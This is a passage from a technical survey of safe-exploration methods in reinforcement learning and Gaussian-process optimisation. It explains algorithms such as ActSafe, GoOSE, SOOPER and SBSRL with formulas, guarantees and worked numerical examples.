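An engine can't jump from one setting to another, so every setting it passes through has to be safe too. *Efficiently computable safety bounds for Gaussian processes* presents a way to estimate, with less computation, the probability that a whole trajectory is safe, and includes a test on a real engine. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, deal with systems that change over time, where old measurements can go out of date.

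### Three rules for what to measure

Measuring where the variance is largest suits a designer who wants an accurate model everywhere, but it can enlarge the safe set slowly, as the SafeMDP test without expanders showed. The expander rule of Sui and colleagues is faster, but it needs a Lipschitz constant to identify the expanders. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, instead calculate how much a reading at one setting would reveal about whether another is safe.

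Let f be the safety function, with a threshold of 0, and let Ψ(z) be 1 if setting z is safe and 0 if it is not. If p is the current probability that z is unsafe, the uncertainty about Ψ(z) is its entropy,

H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is highest, at ln 2 or one bit, when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The agent chooses its next measurement by

max over x in S and over any z of { H[Ψ(z)] − E_y H[Ψ(z) | y] },

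where S is the verified safe set and y is the reading the agent would get at x. The expression in braces is the mutual information between the reading and the safety of z.

The average over y has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy by ln 2 · exp(−cm²), where m = μ(z)/σ(z) and c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46. Their result simplifies if r stands for the squared correlation between the reading at x and the true value of f(z). The information is then

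ln 2 · [exp(−cm²) − √((1 − r)/(1 − kr)) · exp(−cm²/(1 − kr))],

with k = 1 − 2c ≈ 0.08. The squared correlation is r = ρ²σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + ν²), where ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(z), and ν² is the noise variance at x. A reading unrelated to z has r = 0 and gives no information.

Suppose an engineer has verified settings A, B and C, and an unverified setting Z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

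| Setting | Uncertainty σ | Noise ν | Correlation with Z | Information about Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, far from the edge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 bits |
| B, an expander | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 bits |
| C, an expander | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.31 bits |

The variance rule picks A, which is unrelated to Z. The expander rule picks B, the expander with the widest interval, although readings there are so noisy that one would reveal little. The information rule picks C.

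The information rule therefore needs no Lipschitz constant and does not use variance to approximate how much the agent would learn about safety from a reading. It also works on continuous settings, whereas the expander rule usually needs a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. However, the agent must search over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

On 100 random two-dimensional functions, the information rule expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt's expander rule with any of the Lipschitz constants tried. In a one-dimensional test, too small a constant made almost every setting an expander, so StageOpt wasted measurements, while too large a constant could leave no expanders near the threshold. But a version of the expander rule that used the Gaussian process instead of a Lipschitz constant did about as well as the information rule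 on the random functions, so most of the gain on them probably came from dropping the constant. The information rule had a clearer advantage in nine and ten dimensions when one half of the domain was noisier than the other.

Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the agent's uncertainty eventually falls below any chosen level everywhere inside it. This result is weaker than SafeMDP's completeness guarantee because it doesn't establish how much of the reachable safe region the agent will have found.

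### Growing a region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, study an agent that has to learn its own dynamics. For example, a motor might have to balance a pendulum upright. If the pendulum tips too far, the motor is too weak to bring it back. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the policy always returns the system to its goal without leaving the set. The agent is safe as long as it stays in such a region.

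A Lyapunov function v can certify the region. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal, the system never leaves that set of states and eventually reaches the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the designer has a suitable function. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate.

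Because the next state is uncertain, the method requires the upper bound on v at that state to be lower than v at the current one. It checks this condition on a grid and adds a margin to cover the states between grid points.

For example, a trolley might be x metres from its goal, with v equal to the squared distance. The model predicts that the controller will bring the trolley to 0.8x at the next step, with an error of at most 0.05x². If we ignore the grid, the trolley is certain to get closer whenever 0.05x² < 0.2x, which holds when x is under 4 metres. If measurements within those 4 metres halve the possible error everywhere, the certified region grows to 8 metres.

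To reduce the error, the agent measures the state and action for which the bounds on the next value of v are furthest apart. It considers only actions that are sure to keep it inside the region, and it uses the current policy as the backup policy. The agent also updates this policy to the one with the largest region it can certify. The region can therefore grow when either the model or the policy improves.

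Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region lies within the true one and no measurement takes the system outside it. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also verified every state and action that a learner with accuracy ε could verify from the same seed. They assume here that the agent can reach any state in the region to measure it.

The full method is too hard to compute, so the practical version first improves the policy's performance and then calculates the size of the new policy's region. This version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee. It also tries only actions close to the current policy's, because measurements of very different actions are unlikely to enlarge the region.

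The method was tested on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model that had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was larger and the policy much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so this test provides little evidence about how the method would work on robots with more dimensions.

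### ActSafe's safe set of policies

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, verifies the safety of whole policies. The agent knows the reward and cost of each state and action but not the dynamics, which include Gaussian noise. Each episode lasts T steps, and the expected total cost of every policy the agent runs must stay within a budget d. The seed set contains at least one policy that meets this limit.

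After n episodes the agent has a set M_n of models that fit its data. The worst-case cost of a policy π is P_n(π) = max over f in M_n of J_c(π, f). A new policy π enters the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This resembles the Lipschitz rule for states. The agent takes the worst-case cost of a verified neighbour and adds an allowance for the difference between the two policies,

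D(π, π′) = E Σ_t [min{L_c‖Δ_t‖, 2C} + TC · min{L_f‖Δ_t‖/ν, 1}].

Here Δ_t is the difference between the actions the two policies would take at step t, C is the highest possible cost per step, ν is the standard deviation of the noise, and L_c and L_f are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics. The first term accounts for the immediate cost of acting differently, and the second accounts for the cost of reaching different states for the rest of the episode.

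The allowance is very conservative. Suppose T = 10, d = 3, the constants C, L_c, L_f and ν all equal 1, and a verified policy has a worst-case cost of 2. If a new policy's actions differ from the verified policy's by Δ at every step, then D = 10(Δ + 10Δ) = 110Δ, and the new policy qualifies only if Δ is below about 0.009. If more data lowered the worst-case cost to 1, the limit on Δ would double. Increasing T to 100 would increase D to 10,100Δ.

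The agent also could not calculate D exactly, because the expectation is over trajectories under the true dynamics. The rule is mainly useful for showing that the agent has to make its cost estimates for verified policies less pessimistic to expand its safe set.

### Maximising uncertainty along a trajectory

In its first phase ActSafe ignores the task reward. It chooses

π_n = argmax over π in S_n of max over f in M_n of E Σ_t ‖σ_{n−1}(s_t, π(s_t))‖,

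where S_n is the safe set of policies and σ_{n−1}(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about the result of action a in state s. The agent thus receives an intrinsic reward for visiting places its model predicts poorly. It plans with whichever plausible model promises the most uncertainty, but it judges safety with the model that gives the highest cost.

As and colleagues connect this reward to safety by proving that, for every plausible model f,

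|J_c(π, f) − J_c(π, f*)| ≤ B · E Σ_t ‖σ_{n−1}(s_t, π(s_t))‖,

where f* is the true dynamics and B is a factor that depends on T, the noise and the confidence multiplier. The total uncertainty along a policy's trajectory therefore limits the error in its predicted cost. Once even the most uncertain policy in the safe set has a low total, the agent has accurate cost estimates for all of them, and the expansion rule admits their neighbours.

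This is the largest-variance rule applied to trajectories. Like that rule, it can send the agent to uncertain places that don't help it find the edge of the safe set. But the resulting model can predict both a policy's reward and its cost.

The theorem compares the final policy with the best one in a reachable set. Let R₀ be the seed set. For each h from 1 to H, R_h adds every policy π with

J_c(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε for some π′ in R_{h−1}.

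R_H is therefore what a learner could verify in H rounds of expansion if it knew the cost of each verified policy to within ε. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs stays within budget. It also states that after n* episodes, the policy in the safe set with the highest worst-case reward is within ε of the best policy in R_H. The number of episodes must satisfy

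n*/(γβ⁴) ≥ K(H + 1)T⁶/ε²,

where γ is the most information that the episodes could yield, β is the confidence multiplier, and K is a constant for the problem. Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64. Since γ and β also grow with n*, the dynamics have to be smooth enough for the left-hand side to reach that value.

The guarantee depends heavily on H. In the example with T = 10, each round can change the actions by about 0.009 if the safety margin stays the same. A policy whose actions differ from the seed's by 0.9 would then need about 100 rounds. The comparison excludes any better policy that needs more than H rounds.

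### ActSafe with neural networks

The practical version drops D and applies the same cost test as the warehouse robot, so it allows any policy whose own worst-case cost under the current models is within budget. The policies that pass this test need not be a subset of the theoretical safe set, although As and colleagues describe them as one. With an accurate model, a policy could pass even if it were nothing like any policy verified before, so the practical version could make much larger jumps than the expansion rule allows. Such a policy would still be safe as long as the current models included the true dynamics.

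For camera images, the agent trains an ensemble of neural networks on the same data, and each network predicts the next state. The agent treats its model as uncertain where these predictions disagree. Finding the true worst case would be too hard, so the agent adds λ times the disagreement to the predicted cost of each step. The designer tunes the weight λ.

Disagreement therefore raises both a policy's intrinsic reward and its penalised cost. Suppose the budget is 25, λ = 1, and two policies both have a predicted cost of 15, ignoring discounting. One has a total disagreement of 8, so its penalised cost is 23 and the agent may run it. The other has a disagreement of 12 and would earn more intrinsic reward, but its penalised cost is 27, so the agent may not run it. If data from the first policy reduced the second one's disagreement to 9, its penalised cost would fall to 24 and the agent could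 run it.

The agent solves this constrained problem with the log-barrier method LB-SGD. After a set number of episodes, it replaces the intrinsic reward with the task reward and uses the same reward-seeking formula as in the warehouse example. The policy network has 750,000 parameters.

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. Over ten episodes, ActSafe incurred no safety costs, while a version that used only the average model and OPAX, a similar exploration method without a safety limit, both incurred some. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either alternative. In image-based robot tasks, after a warm-up period without safety requirements, it violated the limit much less than earlier methods but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On tasks with sparse rewards, it earned more than a version that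 only sought reward.

In another cart-pole test, the safety limit seems to have made exploration faster. ActSafe learned a good enough model in 1 million exploratory steps, while OPAX failed with 1 million and succeeded with 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to ActSafe having a smaller space to explore. The effect depends on where the reward is, because a safety limit that kept the agent away from useful states would not help.

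### Safe models of random and industrial processes

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, return to the case where learning the model is the goal, but for systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. A few numbers θ define each control plan. The agent learns the probability distribution of the system's state at every time t under each plan. From this it estimates the probability ŝ(θ, t) that the system is in the safe region and the probability r̂(θ, t) that it is in a state from which the operators can reset it.

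A plan that runs until time T is acceptable if

ŝ(θ, t) − β_s σ(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε for every t up to T, and r̂(θ, T) − β_r σ(θ, T) ≥ 1 − ξ.

Here ε and ξ are the tolerated failure probabilities, and β_s and β_r set the degree of caution. The agent samples the acceptable plan and time with the largest uncertainty σ(θ, t), and stops when none has uncertainty above a chosen level η. This produces a model whose errors are at most proportional to η for every acceptable plan, and a list of plans that operators can use for any later task.

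The safety condition applies to each moment separately. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a run has ten periods, with a different tenth of all runs unsafe in each period. The system is then safe with probability 0.9 at every moment, yet every run is unsafe at some point. The method can also require a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, the proof allows on the order of η⁻³ rounds, each with up to the cube of that number of trajectories, so halving η could multiply the total number of trajectories by as much as 4,096. Brogat-Motte and colleagues do not analyse how large the final set of acceptable plans will be.

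They simulated a vehicle in a square area with strong disturbances in one part and tested the model's safety predictions on 1,000 random plans. The mean squared error was 0.002 with no safety limit, 0.37 with a tolerance of 0.5, and 0.70 with a tolerance of 0.1. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for every plan would give an error of at most 0.25, so the models trained with a limit were useless for many of the plans the limit had ruled out. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only acceptable plans, but it shows how much a strict limit can reduce what the model learns.

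Industrial engineers often already have an approximate model. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear model and uses a Gaussian process to learn what that model leaves out. At each step, the controller considers the actions that lower a Lyapunov function even under the worst plausible error, and takes the one closest to the action a known stabilising controller would take. The certified region is the set of states where at least one action lowers the function under that error.

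In a two-dimensional simulation, this region grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds, with no violations. After the fourth round it grew by only 3%, while the model's prediction error fell to about an eighth of its earlier value. An agent exploring only to enlarge the safe region could therefore have stopped much sooner than one exploring to make its model accurate.

A second simulation had three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the safety constraint, one level fell to 44.8%. With the constraint, Tonini and colleagues saw no violations in about 2,000 seconds. The evidence for the certificates is weaker, because the model's 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test values in the first three rounds of the two-dimensional test. The lack of violations in those rounds therefore can't be due to accurate uncertainty estimates.

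### Using up the permitted risk

All of these methods keep exploration inside the verified safe set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) deliberately let the agent step just outside that set. They call a state safe if some policy can keep the probability of ever failing from there at or below a tolerance α. They say their agent explores to learn about safety, whereas agents in most safe reinforcement learning explore to find reward.

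A cautious policy rarely visits the edge of the safe set, so the agent's estimates there stay poor. Huh and Yang therefore train a separate exploratory policy to maximise the estimated probability of failure, using a Lyapunov function to keep that probability at or below α from every state in the safe set. If α = 0.1 and the agent assumes the next cell is certainly fatal, it can still step there with a probability of 0.1. If it keeps returning unharmed, it lowers its estimate of the danger and eventually adds the cell to the safe set.

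In a simple simulation with a failure tolerance of α = 0.2, this agent identified 44% of the true safe set on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. None of the agents exceeded the tolerance, although the guarantee strictly holds only if the estimated failure probabilities are exact. This tolerance allows one run in five to fail, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not for a rover that nobody can repair.

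## Learning safety only where reward calls for it

An agent that maps safety without regard to reward keeps measuring even when no result could change its behaviour. In one simulated example, StageOpt kept measuring settings near the safety threshold although its verified set already contained the best setting. Turchetta and colleagues call this treating the safe set as a "proxy objective". They designed GoOSE to learn about an option's safety only when the reward objective favours trying that option.

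### How GoOSE chooses a measurement

The goal-directed explorer in the corridor example followed the basic loop, in which an adviser that ignores safety proposes an option x* and the agent takes measurements until x* either enters the verified set or leaves the optimistic set. The adviser, which Turchetta and colleagues call an oracle, can be any existing method, such as GP-UCB, which always proposes the option with the highest upper bound on reward.

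The optimistic set allows for ε, the accuracy to which the agent tries to learn safety. An option x passes the Lipschitz rule for this set only if some option z already in the set satisfies

u(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ h.

The rule for the verified set is unchanged, and both sets also require a safe way there and back.

To choose a measurement, GoOSE ranks the options whose safety is still uncertain by how much they would help the agent reach x*. A simple ranking uses the shortest path from each option to x* through the optimistic set. For each uncertain option, starting with the highest ranked, GoOSE looks for verified options whose intervals are wider than ε and whose upper bounds are high enough that a good reading could immediately verify that uncertain option. The agent measures the one with the widest interval.

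In the corridor, the adviser proposes cell 8 when the agent has verified cells 4, 5 and 6. Cell 8 ranks first because it is the proposed cell. To verify it, the agent would need a safety value of at least 4 at cell 4, 3 at cell 5 or 2 at cell 6. The upper bounds there are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so only cell 6 qualifies. The reading at cell 6 verifies cell 7 but lowers cell 6's upper bound to 1.6, below the required 2, so the agent measures cell 7 next. GoOSE skips cell 4 because no reading there could verify cell 8, even though cell 4 was as uncertain as cell 6 at the start.

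If every option had the same rank, GoOSE would choose measurements as SafeMDP does. It would still expand its verified set faster, because it applies the safety rule repeatedly after each measurement. If the lower bound at each state in a chain is high enough to verify the next state, GoOSE adds the whole chain in one round, whereas SafeMDP adds one state per round.

The agent always finishes investigating a proposal. It stops measuring an option once its interval is no wider than ε. When all the relevant intervals are that narrow, u − ε is at most l, so the optimistic test is no easier to pass than the verified one. A proposal still outside the verified set therefore drops out of the optimistic set.

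### The guarantee and its worst case

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits only safe options. They also bound the number of safety measurements by the smallest t that satisfies

t/(β_t·Γ_t) ≥ C·N/ε².

Here √β_t is the confidence multiplier, Γ_t is the most information t measurements could yield, and C depends on the noise. N is the number of options a learner with perfect measurements could verify from the seed. Within the number of measurements given by the formula, the agent can verify everything a learner with accuracy ε could.

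This worst case is a full map because the theorem must hold for every adviser and every ranking. Suppose 20 options lie just outside the verified set, each needs its own measurements, and the agent can verify only the one with the lowest reward. An adviser that starts with the highest reward makes the agent investigate the other 19 first. An adviser designed to learn the reward of every option also needs the full map. But if the adviser proposes only verified options, the agent takes no safety measurements. GoOSE used fewer measurements than full mapping in simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

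The theorem also limits how much reward is lost because the adviser doesn't know the safe set. If the adviser is deterministic, the agent carries out the same proposals as it would if the adviser had known a fixed safe set S from the start. S contains at least everything that a learner with accuracy ε could verify. Suppose the adviser's cumulative regret within S is at most 10√k after k proposals, and each safety measurement adds at most 1 to the regret. The total regret is then at most 10√k plus the number of safety measurements, and that number has a limit that does not grow with k.

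### Stopping a map early

Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP lets the agent stop mapping early. The agent makes a plan using the lower bound on reward for verified states and the upper bound for all others, and it stops mapping if the plan's next step from every verified state leads to a verified state. These bounds make leaving the verified set look as attractive as possible, so a plan that still stays inside is good evidence that the agent has mapped enough.

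The agent then seeks reward only within Y, which can be too narrow. Suppose A and B are neighbouring verified states, the reward is between 0.5 and 0.6 at A and between 0.4 and 1.0 at B, and no unverified state looks better. The plan uses the lower bounds, so the agent stays at A or moves there from B, and Y contains only A. The agent never tries B, although its reward might be 1.0. Planning over the whole verified set would be just as safe and would let the agent learn B's reward.

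Wachi and Sui's theorem on early stopping allows for some loss of this kind. With high probability, after mapping ends, the agent's policy is within

V_max·(Δ + Σ/R_max)

of the best one, where V_max is the highest possible return, R_max is the highest reward and Δ is the permitted probability that the safety bounds fail. Σ reflects the remaining uncertainty about reward and shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is the step at which mapping ends. If R_max = 1, the discount is 0.99 and Σ = 0.1, this term alone allows a shortfall of 10 out of a possible 100. An agent that stops mapping earlier therefore has a weaker guarantee about its reward.

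The test can also keep the agent mapping too long, because it assumes that every state that might be safe will turn out to be safe. Wachi and Sui propose a practical version that takes into account p(s′), the estimated probability that state s′ is safe:

V(s) = max over s′ of p(s′)·[r′(s′) + γV(s′)],

where r′ is the same mix of lower and upper bounds on reward. They do not prove that this version leads to a near-optimal policy.

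Suppose γ = 0.9 and an unverified state gives a reward of 1 per step and has a 50% chance of being safe. Staying there is worth 10 under the original test but 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91, under the practical version. The practical version applies the 50% chance at every step, but the state is either safe on every visit or on none, so the true expected value would be 5 if an unsafe state earned nothing. An agent using the practical version would stop mapping if it had a verified state worth 3, although the chance of a return of 10 might justify continuing.

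Neither version directs the search towards reward, so until the test passes the agent may be taking measurements far from any reward.

### Goals in continuous space

GoOSE needs a finite list of options and simple moves between them, but a car travels through a continuous space and cannot turn on the spot. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues extend goal-directed exploration to such systems. They assume the agent knows its own dynamics but not the safety constraint, such as where the obstacles are.

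The SageMPC algorithm minimises a loss, such as the distance to a destination. In each round it compares two places where the agent could come to rest. The optimistic goal has the lowest loss among places that might be safe, and the verified goal has the lowest loss among places known to be safe. If the verified goal's loss is no higher than the optimistic goal's, the agent goes to the verified goal and stops exploring. Otherwise it looks for a safe place near the optimistic goal where its uncertainty about the constraint is still at least ε, and takes a measurement there.

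Suppose the optimistic goal is the destination and the verified goal is 4 metres short of it, so the agent keeps exploring. If its measurements rule out every place within 4 metres of the destination, it stops, even though most of the surrounding area is still unmapped. Prajapat and colleagues warn that an agent exploring only where the loss is lowest inside the verified set could get stuck in a local minimum, as the reward-seeker did at cell 4.

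The agent can choose measurements for their closeness to a goal because the proof does not require it to measure where it is most uncertain. It requires only that every measurement be at a place whose interval has a width w of at least ε. After n measurements,

nε² ≤ Σw² ≤ C·β_n·Γ_n,

and therefore n/(β_n·Γ_n) ≤ C/ε². With a noise level of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 173. GoOSE's bound has an extra factor N, which grows when designers divide the same area into a finer grid.

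Each round of the basic method has a time limit, so exploration ends after a finite time and its effect on average performance shrinks as the run gets longer. For example, if a car spends 100 seconds exploring and is on average 5 metres further from its destination than necessary during that time, exploration adds an average of 0.5 metres over a 1,000-second run.

The agent must also be able to approach the edge of the verified region and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. Once the pendulum is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid hitting it, so their guarantee excludes such systems. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually meet the requirement.

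### Goals when movement is random

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* keeps GoOSE's way of choosing targets but changes which states count as verified, so that a robot can slip without becoming unsafe or stranded. It starts with the states that pass the Lipschitz rule and keeps a state only if some action there has a positive chance of bringing the robot closer to the previously verified set and no chance of taking it outside the states that passed. Since a slip might still land the robot in a state with no way back, the algorithm repeats the test on the remaining states until it removes no more. From any state that is left, the robot will eventually return to the previously verified set with probability 1.

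The robot may aim for a new state only if every state the move could lead to is among the remaining states. If the corridor floor were slippery, the robot could not aim for cell 9, even though cell 9 itself is safe.

The researchers compared the method with a version of GoOSE that checks whether the next intended state is safe and replans if necessary. In the grid test, a move succeeded with probability 0.35 and otherwise took the robot to one of two diagonal neighbours.

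| Test | GoOSE: goal reached | GoOSE: safety violated | Safe Stochastic Explorer: goal reached | Safe Stochastic Explorer: safety violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 runs | 41.8% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous space, with relaxed bounds | 48.2% | 51.3% | 88.5% | 9.9% |

GoOSE's guarantee assumes deterministic moves, so its failures here do not contradict the theorem, but they show that GoOSE gives little protection to a robot that slips often.

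The continuous version checks where the next move might land but drops the requirement of a safe return, because tracking complicated sets in continuous space is too demanding. The researchers attribute most of its violations and failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. With relaxed bounds, the algorithm reduces its confidence multiplier by 1% whenever it runs out of targets, down to a minimum of 1.45. The robot then reaches its goal more often, but it accepts more risk when it can make no further progress safely.

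### SOOPER

GoOSE uses one rule to choose what to try and another to choose what to measure. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), makes both choices with a single objective. It starts with a cautious backup policy and learns a model of the dynamics as it goes.

During each real episode, the agent keeps track of the cost it has incurred so far, c. At step t it takes its proposed action a only if

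c + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the backup policy. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. SOOPER estimates Q with its average model and, like ActSafe, adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every step.

Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has spent 12 and Q is 9, ignoring discounting. The total is 21, so the agent takes the action, which incurs a cost of 3. It has now spent 15, and the next proposed action has a Q of 11. The total would be 26, so the backup policy takes over. Switching keeps the expected total within budget because the earlier estimate of 21 already included the expected cost of following the backup policy after the first action. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode.

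The agent improves its policy by training on simulated episodes that end as soon as this cost check fails. It then receives a final reward equal to the lowest plausible return that the backup policy would earn from that point. This gives the agent a reason to avoid handovers if it can do better safely, but the penalty for a handover is no more than the backup policy's lower performance. In some earlier methods, designers had to choose this final reward by hand. The simulated problem has no separate cost limit, so ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can solve it.

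The agent also receives a bonus for uncertainty. It maximises the expected discounted sum of

r̃ + (λ_explore + λ_expand)·‖σ‖,

where r̃ is the reward in the simulated problem and σ is the model's uncertainty. One weight encourages the agent to look for better behaviour, and the other encourages it to enlarge the set of policies it can run safely. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so only their sum affects the agent's choice.

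An invented example shows how the bonus can lead to expansion. A car can take a wide route around some obstacles or a tight route between them.

| Route | Reward before handover | Final reward at handover | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40 | no handover | 1 | 41 |
| Tight, at first | 12 | 20 | 10 | 42 |
| Tight, with a better model | 60 | no handover | 2 | 62 |

Without the bonus, the car would take the wide route, which is worth 40 compared with 32 for the tight route. With the bonus, the car tries the tight route until the backup policy takes over. The data from that attempt make the cost estimates less pessimistic, and eventually the car can complete the tight route. A third route with almost no reward would need a much larger bonus before the car tried it.

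The bonus is less selective than GoOSE's search, because the agent earns it for any uncertainty in the model, whether or not that uncertainty affects safety. Unlike in ActSafe's first phase, though, the agent weighs the bonus against the task reward, starting in the first episode.

### SOOPER's regret bound and race-car test

Using a single objective allows Wendl and colleagues to bound the reward lost throughout learning. After N episodes, the cumulative regret is at most of the order of

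Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ is the most information about the dynamics that the data could yield. If Γ grows very slowly, the average loss per episode falls about as fast as in DOPE's bound. The power of 7/2 makes this a demanding condition. If Γ grew as fast as N^(1/7), the bound would be proportional to N and would no longer show that the agent improves.

The proof divides the loss into two parts. The first is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy for the simulated problem. The second is the reward the best safe policy would lose if it had to hand over to the backup policy whenever the cost check failed. Wendl and colleagues argue that both shrink as the model improves, because a more accurate model produces fewer unnecessary handovers.

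They compare the agent with the best safe policy in the whole environment, not just the best one reachable from a seed. This requires assuming that, from every state, the backup policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. That is a strong assumption for a car, since a backup policy that is cautious on an open track may be worse than the best policy at getting out of a narrow gap at speed.

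Bad luck can also cause a handover, because the cost check counts the costs the agent has actually incurred. Suppose the best policy incurs a cost of 50 from an accident in one run out of ten and no cost otherwise. Its expected cost of 5 is within a budget of 10, but after an accident the backup policy must take over even if the model is perfect. More data would not make such handovers rarer, so the argument for convergence is more convincing when costs vary little between runs.

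Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control steps per second. The backup policy came from a simulator and had not learned from the real car. Across five random seeds, the car ended up with roughly twice the backup policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training. This suggests that the method can work on fast hardware. However, the test compared SOOPER only with its starting policy, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

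### SBSRL

A bonus needs a suitable weight. If the weight is too high, the agent explores places that do not matter, and if it is too low, the agent may settle for a poor policy too early. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the bonus by requiring the agent to collect a minimum amount of information in each episode. Their algorithm, SBSRL, chooses a policy π by solving

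maximise J_r(π, μ), subject to

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_m, and J_σ(π, μ) ≥ b.

Here μ is the average model, J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost and J_σ is the total uncertainty that the agent expects to encounter. The margin Δ allows for errors in the sampled models, and b is the minimum amount of information.

In another invented example, a delivery robot has three verified policies and b = 3. The last four columns give the information each policy would provide.

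| Policy | Reward | Episode 1 | Episode 10 | Episode 20 | Episode 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 50 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 45 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Laps of the yard | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In episode 1, the fast route has the highest reward and already provides enough information, so the requirement has no effect. This often happens early in learning, when the agent has so little data that almost any policy is informative. In a simulated pendulum task, Vignola and colleagues found that the requirement made little difference in the first episode. By episode 10 of the example, the fast route no longer provides enough information, so the robot takes the detour.

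By episode 30 no verified policy provides enough information, so the problem has no solution. The safety constraints cannot be the cause, because the agent's initial policy always satisfies them. The predictions of reward and cost must therefore be accurate for every verified policy. The agent stops exploring, drops the information requirement and chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, which is the fast route.

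Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the cost budget on average. SBSRL also stops after a finite number of episodes, at most on the order of Γ³/ε², and its final policy is within ε of the best one in a comparison set. That set contains the policies the agent could reach from a starting policy through gradual changes while staying below the budget by a certain margin. It excludes better policies that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

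The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the true dynamics. The number of samples that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp[−k(B²/2 + φ)]),

where k is the number of state dimensions, B limits the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, one dimension requires 444 models and four dimensions require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover the smaller number.

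They also tested a version with an ensemble of neural networks on a real race car, starting from a policy trained on recorded data. Over three seeds, the car improved on that policy and stayed within the safety limit. A version that checked only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs during training.

The information requirement replaces the bonus weight with a threshold, b, which the designer also has to choose. The theorem sets b in proportion to ε, so a more accurate final policy requires a lower threshold and usually more episodes. In the pendulum task, a threshold higher than the theory prescribes could speed up learning.

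SBSRL's stopping rule also brings it closer to full mapping than its objective suggests. In episode 20 of the example, only laps of the yard still provide enough information, so the robot has to drive them for a reward of 5. Even if the yard could never yield a reward above 10, the robot could not stop until it had learned about the yard. A test like Wachi and Sui's could let the robot skip those laps, provided that nothing it might learn in the yard could help it verify a better route.

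## Can reward-seeking alone reach the best safe policy?

An agent that seeks only reward would never drive laps of the yard, so it would miss any better route that those laps could have helped it verify. As and colleagues make this objection in general form. They argue that two standard ways of seeking reward do not meet the need to expand the safe set. One is optimism about reward, and the other is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. The argument has three premises:

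1. The best safe policy may lie outside the verified safe set.
2. Only measurements near the edge of the set can enlarge it.
3. When the options near the edge pay little, an agent that seeks reward has no reason to measure them.

If all three conditions hold, the agent settles for the best policy in a set that has stopped growing. "Best" here means the best policy that some safe learner could reach from the same seed.

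### Is the best policy already verified?

If the verified set contains the best policy, the agent can find it by ordinary reinforcement learning inside the set. Designers with an accurate model can often make sure the set contains that policy, as the theorem about perfect filters showed.

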